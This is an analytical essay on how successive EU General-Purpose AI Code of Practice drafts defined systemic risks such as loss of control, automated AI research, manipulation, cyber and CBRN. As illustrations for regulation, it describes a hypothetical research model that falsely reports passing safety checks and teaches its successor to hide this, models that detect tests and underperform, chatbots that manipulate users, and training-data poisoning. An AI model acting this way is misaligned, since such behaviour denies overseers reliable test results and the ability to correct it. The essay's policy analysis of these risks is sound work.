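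The ban can still affect how providers test their products. A company can hardly know whether its system foreseeably produces abuse material, or whether its safeguards work, unless someone tries to make the system produce it. Such testing could itself be a crime when the material is CSAM. The EU regulation allows legitimate testing of a system's compliance where national law provides a defence, so what testers may do can depend on the country they work in.

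The regulation's recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what users type and receive. An app developer that rents access to someone else's model can add filters but usually can't clean the training data. This supports the campaigners' point that the model's provider is partly responsible, even though lawmakers wrote the ban for systems.

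## Loss of control and automated AI research

Two of the six risks in the first draft, loss of control and automated AI research, concerned developers losing control of their AI. Loss of control is the danger that a model acts in ways its developers don't want and can't stop or correct. Automated AI research means using models to build better models, for instance by having them write training code, plan experiments and analyse the results. In December 2024 the chairs moved automated research into the entry on loss of control, where it has stayed.

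### What each version covers

| Text | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | Separate entry: could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to "unpredictable developments" of models with systemic risk |
| Second draft | "Inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", which may threaten public safety or lead to other systemic risks | Example of a capability behind the risk: could "greatly accelerate" research and lead to "unpredictable developments" |
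| Third draft | "Inability to oversee and control" autonomous models, which may cause "large-scale safety or security threats" or other systemic risks | Capability included in the risk: could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of models with systemic risk "without adequate risk mitigations" |
| Final Code | "Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | One of eight possible causes: "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" |

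The definition of loss of control in the European Commission's first draft is almost circular and mentions no cause or harm. The entry on automated research is more informative because it describes how AI development could become fast and unpredictable, a danger that could arise even if every model followed its instructions.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept most of that wording, but only as an example, and renamed the whole entry "loss of human oversight". This was a poor label because oversight means being able to see what a model is doing, while control means being able to change it. An engineer might read every message a model sends and still be unable to stop copies of it running on other people's servers. The draft also listed "level of human oversight" as a source of risk, so nearly the same phrase described both the risk and one of its causes. The chairs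 went back to "loss of control" in March 2025, after stakeholders told them it was clearer.

In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs made a more important change to the wording on automated research, without commenting on it. They deleted the reference to acceleration and kept only the concern that automated research could produce dangerous new models without adequate safeguards. Fast research was therefore no longer a concern in itself if safeguards kept up. They also covered deliberate causes, writing that loss of control could follow from "intentional modifications, or attempts to bypass safeguards".

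Samwald and colleagues removed that sentence from the final Code, along with the requirement that the threats be large-scale, and added power-seeking to the causes. It's now less clear whether the entry covers someone who deliberately frees a model from human control, although the sources of risk still include removing a model's guardrails. But the final definition is much easier to test. A provider can tell a model to stop halfway through a long task and see whether it does, or retrain it and check whether its behaviour really changes.

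### Whether a capability can be a risk

The chairs never gave a reason for the merger itself. The closest they came was in their note on the second draft's taxonomy, where they wrote that they had clarified that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but should be considered in risk analysis. They meant this for the whole taxonomy, but it may explain the merger, since they added automated AI research to the list of capabilities in the same draft.

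The difference between a capability and a risk partly explains the change to the entry on automated AI research. A capability is something a model can do, while a risk, as the AI Act defines it, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The entry on cyber offence also begins with a capability, but that capability leads to an obvious harm, large attacks on computer systems. The entry on automated research gave only "unpredictable developments" as the result, and these might be good or bad. If the chairs wanted every entry to name a harm, they had to rewrite or remove this one.

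But the principle doesn't explain why automated research belongs under loss of control. A model that speeds up AI research could just as well speed up the arrival of models that help people make weapons or manipulate voters. If automated research contributes to many risks, it fits most naturally on the list of capabilities, which signatories consult for every risk. The chairs put it on that list but also included it under loss of control.

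The principle is awkward for loss of control, which by that standard is also a step on the way to harm. A model that nobody can shut down does no damage if it only suggests recipes. The chairs came close to accepting this when they wrote, in both the second and third drafts, that loss of control might lead to "the realisation of other systemic risks".

A better argument for the merger, which the chairs didn't make, is that nobody wants to lose control of a model, whereas many people want faster research, including research into AI. It therefore makes sense to require companies to assess loss of control and to treat automated research as one way it could happen. The weakness of this argument is that automated research could have other bad outcomes too.

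Recital 110 of the Act gives some support to listing loss of control and automated AI research separately. It mentions unintended problems of control and, separately, the risk of models replicating themselves or "training other models". The recital's examples overlap, so it doesn't oblige the chairs to give each risk its own entry, but the legislators evidently saw some point in naming both.

### Two ways for automated research to go wrong

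Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every 12 months. It then puts its current model in charge of most of the research, and the next model is ready in three months. Researchers approve every plan, and every model stops when they tell it to.

The final Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. That was 8% of the laboratory's old one-year cycle but is about a third of its new three-month cycle, which creates a strong temptation to cut the tests short. If each new model is better at finding weaknesses in software, outside companies also have only three months to repair theirs, instead of a year.

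Nobody has lost control of anything in this example, but the first draft would still have required the laboratory to treat its automated research as a systemic risk. The final Code requires it to test each new model for the four specified risks, but the Code's definition of loss of control doesn't cover the harm from speed alone. The laboratory would have to assess that harm only if it identified it as a separate systemic risk, for example to public security. The same applies to the risk that one company gets so far ahead of its competitors that it gains too much power, which the final Code covers only through its example of "concentration of power".

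Now suppose the model in charge of the research sometimes reports a pass when one of its experiments fails a safety check. It also prepares the training data for its successor, which learns to do the same and hides it better. After a few rounds, the researchers can't trust their test results, and they can't tell whether their attempts to correct the newest model have worked.

This case is loss of control in the final Code's sense because people can no longer reliably modify the model, and it resulted from automated research. The merged entry suits the case well, because the laboratory's research methods and its control over its models would probably have been hard to assess separately, as the first draft required.

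### What critics and supporters said

The clearest request for the chairs to drop automated research from the list came from ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the committee argued that a faster pace of AI development "should not be seen as detrimental to the European scientific community". It also thought that one of the related capabilities, long-horizon planning and forecasting, was too generic, because businesses routinely use machine learning for harmless purposes such as predicting demand.

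The committee repeated its recommendation in January 2025, in a second set of *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025). It complained that the chairs hadn't considered the recommendation and had made no further changes. This wasn't quite accurate, since the separate entry was gone and the committee was still quoting its old heading. But the complaint was right in substance, because signatories still had to consider automated research as part of another mandatory risk.

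The committee's argument doesn't fully support its complaint, because faster research can be good for scientists and still be dangerous. The second draft had already noted that many of the listed capabilities were important for beneficial uses. Still, the phrase the committee objected to in January, about greatly accelerating AI research, disappeared in March. The chairs didn't say whether the objection led to the change.

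Hugging Face objected on different grounds in December 2024, writing that automated research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard". The chairs announced nearly the same principle a week later. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the new draft as based on feedback on the first, so the objection may have had some influence, but the chairs did not attribute the principle to anyone.

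Hugging Face also objected that loss of control had no clear definition or threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about and who or what would cause it. This was a fair criticism of the first draft, which covered loss of control in a single line. CDT (2024) complained more generally that the taxonomy favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

In March 2025 Hugging Face turned to the evidence. The chairs had cited research on loss of control in the FAQ that accompanied the third draft, and the company called this work "of marginal value at best". Its main complaints were these:

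- Most of the research came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful.
- The researchers described models in terms that were too human.
- They disclosed too little about the systems they had tested, especially the training data.

The point about training data is the strongest, because if a model lies in an experiment, outsiders need to know what it learned from before they can say whether the behaviour would appear elsewhere. The conflict of interest is real, but a company that sells a model to banks also has little to gain from publishing evidence that the model deceives people. The third draft's glossary defines one of the human terms, deception, as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", including when a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. A provider can look for that behaviour without deciding whether the model has intentions.

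Some people who work on AI safety wanted loss of control on the list because companies would then have to manage it by default. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, welcomed this requirement for all four named risks. Until then, he said, companies had been choosing which risks to cover. One company's safety framework might cover persuasion and another's hacking, and he could think of no laboratory, except perhaps Google DeepMind, that covered all the usual risks. Loss of control is easy to leave out of such a framework because customers are unlikely to complain about it.

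Campos also pointed out that companies almost never published the scenarios they were worried about. The final Code requires signatories to develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, which partly meets Hugging Face's demand for a threat model. However, each company writes its own scenarios, so two companies could assess different dangers under the same heading.

*All Governances Papers*, a page on the policy work of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the Code as one of several laws and policies that address loss of control without an "actionable, shared understanding" of the term. Hugging Face had argued that the risk should be optional because it lacked a clear definition. Apollo Research responded to the same problem with a report that proposes a taxonomy of loss of control and ways for governments to prepare for it.

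### Why it stayed when discrimination went

The chairs gave general reasons for shortening the list in March 2025 but didn't apply them to loss of control. Any explanation of why loss of control stayed on the list and discrimination didn't is therefore an inference.

Loss of control fits both of the chairs' reasons better. To escape its makers' control in any way that matters, a model has to work alone for long periods, plan ahead and perhaps notice when someone is testing it. Small, cheap models are bad at this, so the risk is easier to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. The other laws the chairs mentioned also do little to address it. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act don't require a company to show that it can shut down its own model. The AI Act does have rules on human oversight, but they apply to high-risk products such as hiring tools, not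 to a model that runs experiments inside a laboratory.

Recital 110 doesn't explain why loss of control and discrimination were treated differently, because, as CDT points out, it names both. The strength of the evidence doesn't explain it either. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, while the studies of loss of control were newer and, if Hugging Face was right, hard for outsiders to check. In the same draft that removed discrimination, the chairs deleted a consideration that favoured risks with a demonstrated method of assessment. Whatever the chairs' reason for deleting it, that consideration would have counted against loss of control more than against most other risks.

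Under the precautionary principle in the final Code's recitals, signatories should take account of where research and development is heading. That is a good reason to assess loss of control before it has harmed anyone, but it doesn't justify making a better-documented risk optional.

### Automated research in the final Code

The final Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among fourteen capabilities that are sources of systemic risk, and also refers to them in its definition of loss of control. Automated research can also affect what signatories must do under rules that don't mention it. They have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and those dates get earlier if models are doing the research. They also have to reassess their safety framework if an upcoming change in how they develop models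 could make the risks unacceptable.

The share of a company's research that is automated doesn't show whether the company is losing control. It could hand 90% of the work to a model that it can stop at any moment, or hand over 5% and miss a flaw that spreads to every later model. A regulator could learn more from the share about the pace of development, which was the subject of the separate entry that the chairs removed in December 2024.

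A model can do research inside a company long before its release, which makes it harder to decide when to assess its risks. The final Code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Until then, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, and go further if the results warrant it. In the third draft, the chairs asked signatories to "consider notifying" the AI Office when they used a powerful unreleased model solely to develop another one for the market. The chairs left open whether such use would itself count as placing the unreleased model on the EU market.

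## Manipulation, cyber offence and weapons risks

Harmful manipulation, cyber offence and CBRN risks stayed on the mandatory list in all four texts, but the chairs repeatedly rewrote the descriptions. The manipulation entry changed the most. In November 2024 it covered false information whether or not anyone meant to deceive, but by July 2025 it covered only "strategic" influence on what people believe and do.

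### From disinformation to manipulation

The European Commission's first draft has an entry called "persuasion and manipulation", which also covers large-scale disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately) and misinformation (falsehoods spread without intent to deceive). The examples of harm are election interference, loss of trust in the media, and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

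That last example can happen without propaganda or any other attempt to persuade. If millions of pupils ask the same model what caused the First World War and get the same tidy answer, they may all end up with one simple view of a disputed question, even if every sentence in the answer is accurate.

Five weeks later, the chairs cut most of this from the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The new entry is called "large-scale, harmful manipulation", and its examples are large-scale election interference and "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns" that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. The chairs removed the references to disinformation, misinformation, trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge. They also dropped "persuasion" from the title, which made it clearer that persuasion such as a government's anti-smoking campaign isn't a systemic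 risk.

The chairs also wrote the capability test into the entry, which they did for no other risk on that list. The manipulation had to be "specific to high-impact capabilities of models such as autonomy, persuasion, and manipulation". This wording is partly circular, but it would still exclude some cases. The entry probably wouldn't cover a propaganda office that uses a cheap model to mass-produce slogans, but it would cover one that uses an advanced model to run thousands of believable online personalities.

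The chairs gave no reason for these cuts. Their principle that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" might explain why they dropped persuasion, but not misinformation, which isn't a capability. The AI Office's call for a workshop on 13 December 2024, six days before the second draft, still listed disinformation as a separate systemic risk, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*.

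### A definition borrowed from the Act's bans

In the European Commission's third draft, manipulation means the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons". The distortion must cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. Much of this wording comes from Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. The entry also refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban.

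Borrowing the ban's definition gave companies a test their lawyers already had to know. But the ban mainly concerns people making harmful choices, and it is poorly suited to public debate. Under the third draft, a campaign that convinced a million people that a safe vaccine was dangerous would count only once it affected their decisions. The entry also no longer mentioned elections or democratic values. A changed vote is a decision, but it is hard to identify which voter has suffered significant harm.

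In other respects the third draft was broader than the second. It added the manipulation of "high-stakes decision makers", so a model that misled a single finance minister could be covered if the consequences were large enough. It also added large-scale fraud and models' propensity to manipulate, so a provider had to consider whether its model tended to manipulate as well as whether it could.

The chairs also added a rule of thumb that was much broader than the definition, which required large-scale harm. Under the rule of thumb, a risk of harmful manipulation existed unless the provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that its model would enable an AI system to use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The intentions of the company behind that system didn't matter. Almost any fluent model can write a deceptive sales script, so few providers could have ruled this out.

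### The final wording

The final Code defines the manipulation risk as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The entry stresses long exchanges with a model and influence that people don't notice or can't reasonably detect. It again mentions damage to democratic processes.

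Adding "beliefs" solves the vaccine problem, because the provider no longer has to wait for a decision. The entry also no longer includes the rule of thumb or the requirement of significant harm. Without that requirement, much depends on the word "distortion", which the entry doesn't define. For example, a political party that uses a model to send every voter a truthful letter about the issue they care about most is engaged in persuasion and personalised targeting of a large population, but people could disagree about whether it is distorting anyone's beliefs.

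The new word "strategic" also makes it unclear whether the final text covers manipulation that nobody intended. For example, a companion chatbot might learn from user feedback that people stay subscribed when it makes them feel guilty about leaving, without anyone at the company planning this. The third draft would have covered the chatbot if the harm were large enough, since it included propensities regardless of intention. Under the final text, coverage depends on whether a model can have a strategy of its own. The list of risk sources still includes a tendency to manipulate or deceive, so a signatory has good reason to test for it.

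The table shows how each version of the entry would apply to five cases. The answers are interpretations of the wording and do not consider whether each case would meet the Act's general test for systemic risk.

| Case | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign sends personalised lies to millions of voters | Covered | Covered, if it depends on advanced capabilities | Covered only if the changed votes count as significant harm | Covered |
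| A chatbot mistakenly gives many voters the wrong registration deadline | Covered, as misinformation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model deceives one finance minister | Doubtful, because the entry requires large scale | Doubtful, for the same reason | Covered, if the harm is large-scale | Covered |
| A companion chatbot learns to manipulate its users without anyone intending it | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered, if the harm is large-scale | Doubtful |
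| Millions of pupils learn the same oversimplified history | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### False information without a manipulator

In the second case, three million people ask a chatbot how to register for a national election, and it gives 2% of them the wrong deadline. That is 60,000 people, enough to affect a close result if many of them miss the real date. A hostile government would need a large operation to keep that many people from voting, and a signatory would have to assess the risk that its model could help. Under the shorter entry, the signatory doesn't have to assess the chatbot's accidental error as manipulation, although false content and democratic processes remain among the examples it draws on when it lists other possible risks.

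The accidental version also fits the capability test badly. Better models usually make fewer mistakes of this kind, but more people then rely on them. If the error rate fell to 1% while the number of users rose to 12 million, 120,000 people would get the wrong date, twice as many as before, because of the model's wider reach.

Some cases fall between accident and manipulation. In *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the EU official Chiara Zannini warned about people who covertly manipulate what chatbots say. One method is to pollute training data. For example, a government could fill the web with false articles about a neighbouring country, and a chatbot trained on them might repeat the claims to users who ask innocent questions.

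This case involves a manipulator with a strategy and a large audience, so the opening words of the final entry seem to fit. But the manipulator never uses the model and needs it only to be easy to deceive, not persuasive. A small model may be as easy to deceive as an advanced one. Under the final Code's recitals, signatories are to interpret the appendix in good faith when in doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Severity favours including this case, but the definition's focus on high-impact capabilities counts against it.

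### Arguments about the manipulation entry

Hugging Face doubted that a provider could measure manipulation in a model and wanted the manipulation entry made optional. CDT Europe asked for more explicit protection of free expression, which would have narrowed the entry. Campos welcomed a duty to manage all four named risks.

Hacker and colleagues question whether large-scale manipulation is specific to advanced models. Their doubt is reasonable for mass-produced text, which less advanced models write well enough. It is less convincing for the long, tailored conversations that the third draft and the final Code emphasise, because a model has to keep track of what someone said, work out what persuades them and adjust. The change of emphasis made the manipulation entry easier to defend under the capability test, whether or not the chairs intended that.

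The chairs never answered these points individually. One of their general reasons for shortening the list in March 2025 was overlap with other laws. This may explain why they left off false content, since the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to public debate. The chairs had also named the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in their opening statements to the first two drafts, as one of the documents that informed their work.

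*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), gives a reason to doubt that these laws are enough. It argues that EU rules focus mainly on technical risk management, identifiable individual harm and illegal content, so harms to society as a whole tend not to fit any legal category. For example, the chatbot's wrong registration deadline probably isn't illegal content, and each voter has lost only one vote among millions.

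### Cyber offence and CBRN: from abilities to consequences

The chairs changed the other two entries more consistently. The first draft's entry on cyber offence described abilities, and later versions increasingly described what attackers could achieve with them.

| Text | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation" | "Dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks |
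| Second draft | Offensive capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Enabling weapons attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors" |
| Third draft | Nearly the same, with "operational use" added | Enabling "attacks or accidents", including by lowering barriers or increasing the potential impact |
| Final Code | Enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks, including by significantly lowering barriers or significantly increasing the potential impact | Nearly the same as in the third draft, but the increase in impact must be significant, and the entry also covers release, distribution and related materials |

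The first cyber entry named only the ability to find vulnerabilities. Security teams use that ability to repair their own software, which makes everyone safer, but the entry treated a model that helps them as the same risk as one that helps criminals. Once the entry referred to large-scale attacks, providers had to consider whether a model would help attackers more than defenders. The first draft already included the "offence-defence balance" in its list of risk sources, and every later version kept it there.

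The CBRN entry needed less revision because it referred to attacks from the start. The second draft dropped the phrase "dual-use science", which means knowledge with both peaceful and military applications and so describes much of chemistry and biology. It also added a note that the entry was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research". The chairs removed the note in March 2025, but a recital in the final Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

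The wording about lowering barriers first appeared in the CBRN entry, and the chairs extended it to cyber offence only in the final Code. It distinguishes lowering barriers, where a model lets people carry out an attack they previously lacked the skill for, from increasing impact, where it lets a skilled group do more damage than it could have done alone. A provider could miss the first kind of harm by testing its model only with experts, or the second by testing only with beginners.

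Cyber offence still has a higher threshold than CBRN risks, because the attacks have to be both large-scale and sophisticated. A large number of crude scam emails might not qualify. The CBRN entry sets no minimum scale for an attack, and since the third draft it has also covered accidents, such as an unintended release from a laboratory. The chairs didn't explain the difference, though they might understandably tolerate a small computer intrusion more readily than a small chemical attack.

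Both entries now depend on a comparison, but neither specifies the baseline. A provider could compare its model with a search engine, its own previous model or the best model already available. If a competitor's model has already made an attack easy, a provider could argue that its own model does not lower any barriers. As more providers make this argument, each becomes less responsible for the total danger.

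The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, discussed a related argument on 17 July 2026. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company consider going further with its own models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

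### The Taskforce's work on manipulation scenarios

The Taskforce had discussed harmful manipulation at its previous meeting, in March 2026. Signatories must write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify, which is harder for manipulation than for a cyberattack, whose target and damage are usually clear. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a discussion about defining realistic scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* also mentions agentic systems, in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision.

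The choice of setting affects what a test can find. In a chatbot scenario, testers might measure whether a user changes their mind after an hour's conversation. In an agentic scenario, a model might run hundreds of social media accounts without having a long conversation with anyone, and testers would have to measure what readers believe after seeing the same claim from many apparently independent people. A provider that wrote only the chatbot scenario could miss this second danger and conclude that its model was safe.

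Under the final Code, testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario. A few cleverly worded instructions may be enough if the manipulator is a lone fraudster, but testers may have to retrain the model and connect it to other software if the manipulator is a foreign intelligence service.

Participants also discussed forecasts of when models would reach higher levels of risk. The final Code already requires such estimates for risks with defined tiers, although Digital Watch presents this as a proposal for a new requirement. Participants also considered combining companies' estimates into a regularly updated industry-wide forecast. The Code already lets signatories take such joint estimates into account. Both summaries describe work in progress, and CADE expected further work to refine the methods and clarify how companies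 should apply them.

The AI Office was also preparing its own tests for manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help the office assess risks from general-purpose models. Each of the four risks on the mandatory list, including harmful manipulation, has its own lot, and the work includes running risk-modelling workshops and developing evaluations. A fifth lot covers "sociotechnical risks", so the office's preparations went beyond the four listed risks.

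### Manipulation in companies' safety frameworks

On 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It created a Critical Capability Level for manipulation, a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes contexts.

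Like the final Code, this definition includes beliefs. But it covers only misuse, so a model that manipulates people without anyone asking it to would have to come under another part of the framework. In April 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) still grouped manipulation with CBRN and cyber risks under misuse and dealt with misalignment separately.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and describes how it tests for the risk with human participants. Researchers record each person's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign people to one of three groups: one uses no AI, one uses a model that isn't explicitly told to steer them, and one uses a model that is. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe what people do, and tell them the purpose of the study. They measure how well manipulation works and how often the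 model attempts it.

This design partly answers Hugging Face's objection that nobody can measure manipulation in a model. The group without AI provides a baseline, and the group whose model isn't explicitly told to steer people can reveal manipulation that nobody requested. The objection still partly holds, because a change of attitude during a study may not last until an election, and volunteers may be more or less trusting than ordinary voters.

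Anthropic assesses manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the policy's thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The framework's risks closely match the four on the Code's mandatory list. This suggests that the list influenced what Anthropic assesses, though the company doesn't give that as its reason.

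Another provider's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the Code's four risks as its main categories and sets tiers for each according to what the model can do. For manipulation, this reverses the chairs' move from abilities to consequences. This is practical because a company can measure how persuasive its model is before release but can only estimate the effect on a population. But a tier based on persuasiveness alone would be the same for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million, even though the second could influence far more people.

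## The duty to look for risks beyond the named ones

Suppose 60 European banks use the same AI model to check payments for fraud, and it starts rejecting ordinary salary payments at all of them at once. None of the four risks on the mandatory list covers an accident like this. A signatory must assess the risk in full only if it identifies the risk in its own search for further risks and concludes that the risk is systemic.

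The chairs rewrote the rules for finding risks beyond the named ones in every version of the Code. Legislators and civil society groups publicly protested against the rules in the third draft, from March 2025.

### From "may identify" to "compiling a list"

| Text | Operative words | When a signatory has to assess an unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" | Only if it chooses to identify the risk |
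| Second draft | Signatories "commit to considering the following risks when identifying additional systemic risks" | If it decides to add the risk after considering it |
| Third draft | Signatories "shall additionally select those other systemic risks" | If the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code | Signatories identify risks by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic" | If it analyses the risk and concludes that it is systemic |

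The first draft only permitted companies to look for systemic risks beyond the six it named, which they could already do. A signatory could comply with this part of the Code by assessing only those six, though Article 55 of the AI Act still required it to assess every systemic risk.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commits signatories to "referring to and using" the chairs' ten considerations for choosing risks as a basis for adding risks. Signatories are only "encouraged" to consider other risks and "invited" to consult outside experts and affected groups. A company could have discussed further risks briefly, added none of them and still met its commitment.

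A provider also had a reason not to add risks beyond the named ones, because each risk it identified needed its own tiers, mitigations and forecasts. The chairs proposed to measure success by the percentage of identified risks that had an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%, which is easiest to reach by identifying fewer risks. They dropped this indicator and others from the next draft, including one on gathering background information that they described as vulnerable to gaming.

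The European Commission's third draft was the first version to oblige signatories to assess risks outside the mandatory list, at least in some circumstances. Under Measure II.3.1, they "shall" select any other systemic risk that meets two conditions. The draft is easy to misread because its appendix sounds weaker, offering other types of risk "for potential consideration".

The conditions gave providers a lot of discretion, however. The duty applied where "it can be reasonably foreseen" that the model would pose the risk, but no step required the provider to search for such risks. The provider had to take the appendix into account only "as appropriate". The risk also had to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the provider's own model, whereas Article 3(65) of the Act refers to those of general-purpose models in general. If the Commission designates a model because of its impact,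 the provider could therefore argue that the model has no high-impact capabilities, so no further risk can be specific to them.

Under the final Code by Samwald and colleagues, signatories first list the risks that "could" be systemic. They "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1 to write this list. They apply the capability test only afterwards, when they consider the essential characteristics of systemic risks.

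### The protests of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft appeared, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act published a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen. They came from four political groups and included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Member States during the Spanish presidency of the Council. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become entirely voluntary and said they had never intended this.

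The negotiators mainly argued that the chairs had confused whether the rules on systemic risk apply to a model with which risks its provider must then assess. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine only whether the rules apply. Once they do, the provider must assess every kind of systemic risk in the definition, much as a very large platform must under the Digital Services Act. This argument has the same weakness as CDT's version, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition of the risk itself. The argument is stronger for models that the Commission designates for their impact, since it would make little sense to regulate a model because so many people use it and then leave out the risks that come from that wide use.

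They also cited EU case law under which only the legislature may decide the essential rules of a law, and concluded that a code of practice could not narrow the Act. The Code did not formally do so, because providers kept the same duty under Article 55. But providers use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so a risk that the Code treats as optional may get little attention.

"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, because Measure II.3.1 used the word "shall". The negotiators can say with authority what they meant by the Act, but that doesn't remove a condition from the text that both institutions adopted.

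5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories followed with their joint civil society letter, which sets out six consequences of the third draft:

- Providers would select optional risks instead of investigating which risks their models pose.
- Responsibility would shift to the companies that build products on the models.
- Independent assessors would examine only the risks that providers had identified.
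- Providers could refuse to tell those companies about risks they hadn't selected.
- The Code would be a poor basis for technical standards, because fundamental rights would appear in it only as information.
- The Code would depart from the international consensus in the International AI Safety Report.

The points about assessors and product companies are the most persuasive. If a provider never selects the risk of a bank failure, an outside assessor has no reason to test for it, and the banks may never hear about it. The worry about standards is also reasonable. In the preamble to the third draft, the chairs described the Code as a possible "bridge" to a harmonised standard, and the people who write that standard may well start from the Code's list.

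The complaint about optional selection is partly right. As the signatories said, the draft had no process for finding further systemic risks, and the final Code has one. But even under the draft, a provider could not lawfully ignore a further systemic risk that met both conditions.

Three days after the negotiators' letter, Tech Policy Press published an essay on the draft by Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, and Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser to Benifei. These protests were connected, since Harris and CDT Europe had also signed the civil society letter and the essay cites both letters.

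The three authors wrote that the second category of risks had gone from "additional" to "optional". Their evidence is a note in which the chairs called risk tiers optional for risks outside the mandatory list. That note is about how a signatory assesses a risk it has already selected, not whether it must select the risk, so it doesn't support the essay's broader claim.

Their example of DeepSeek's R1 is more useful. By its maker's account, the model fell below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it, for instance because of its number of users. They argued that if DeepSeek then signed the Code, it wouldn't have to address harmful bias or disinformation at all. That claim is too strong if those risks were foreseeable and came from advanced capabilities. But in that case DeepSeek could have pointed out that the Commission had designated R1 for its popularity,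 and the third draft didn't adequately address that objection.

The paper also reports that the legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and Caroli was in a position to know. The Hiroshima code lists discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic values among the risks to which organisations "commit to devote attention". This supports a wide search for risks, but it is weaker support for a full assessment of each one, since devoting attention to a risk is closer to considering it than to testing a model for it.

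The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, signed the civil society letter but took a milder tone in its own statement. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft and the range of risks had narrowed. She compared models to car engines, saying it is easier to set safety standards for an engine than to certify each car that uses it. She also welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid independent assessment, and called the draft as a whole "significant progress".

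The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, was much blunter. It called the downgrading of fundamental rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and recommended that the chairs replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout. That would have strengthened the second draft's rules on further risks, which used the word "encouraged". It would have changed little in Measure II.3.1, which already had "shall" but was weakened by its conditions.

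### The case for a short, predictable list

The providers' arguments are harder to find in public. Companies could present them in workshops with the chairs and in survey answers that the AI Office promised to keep confidential. Some appear in the chairs' notes and in comments that companies published themselves.

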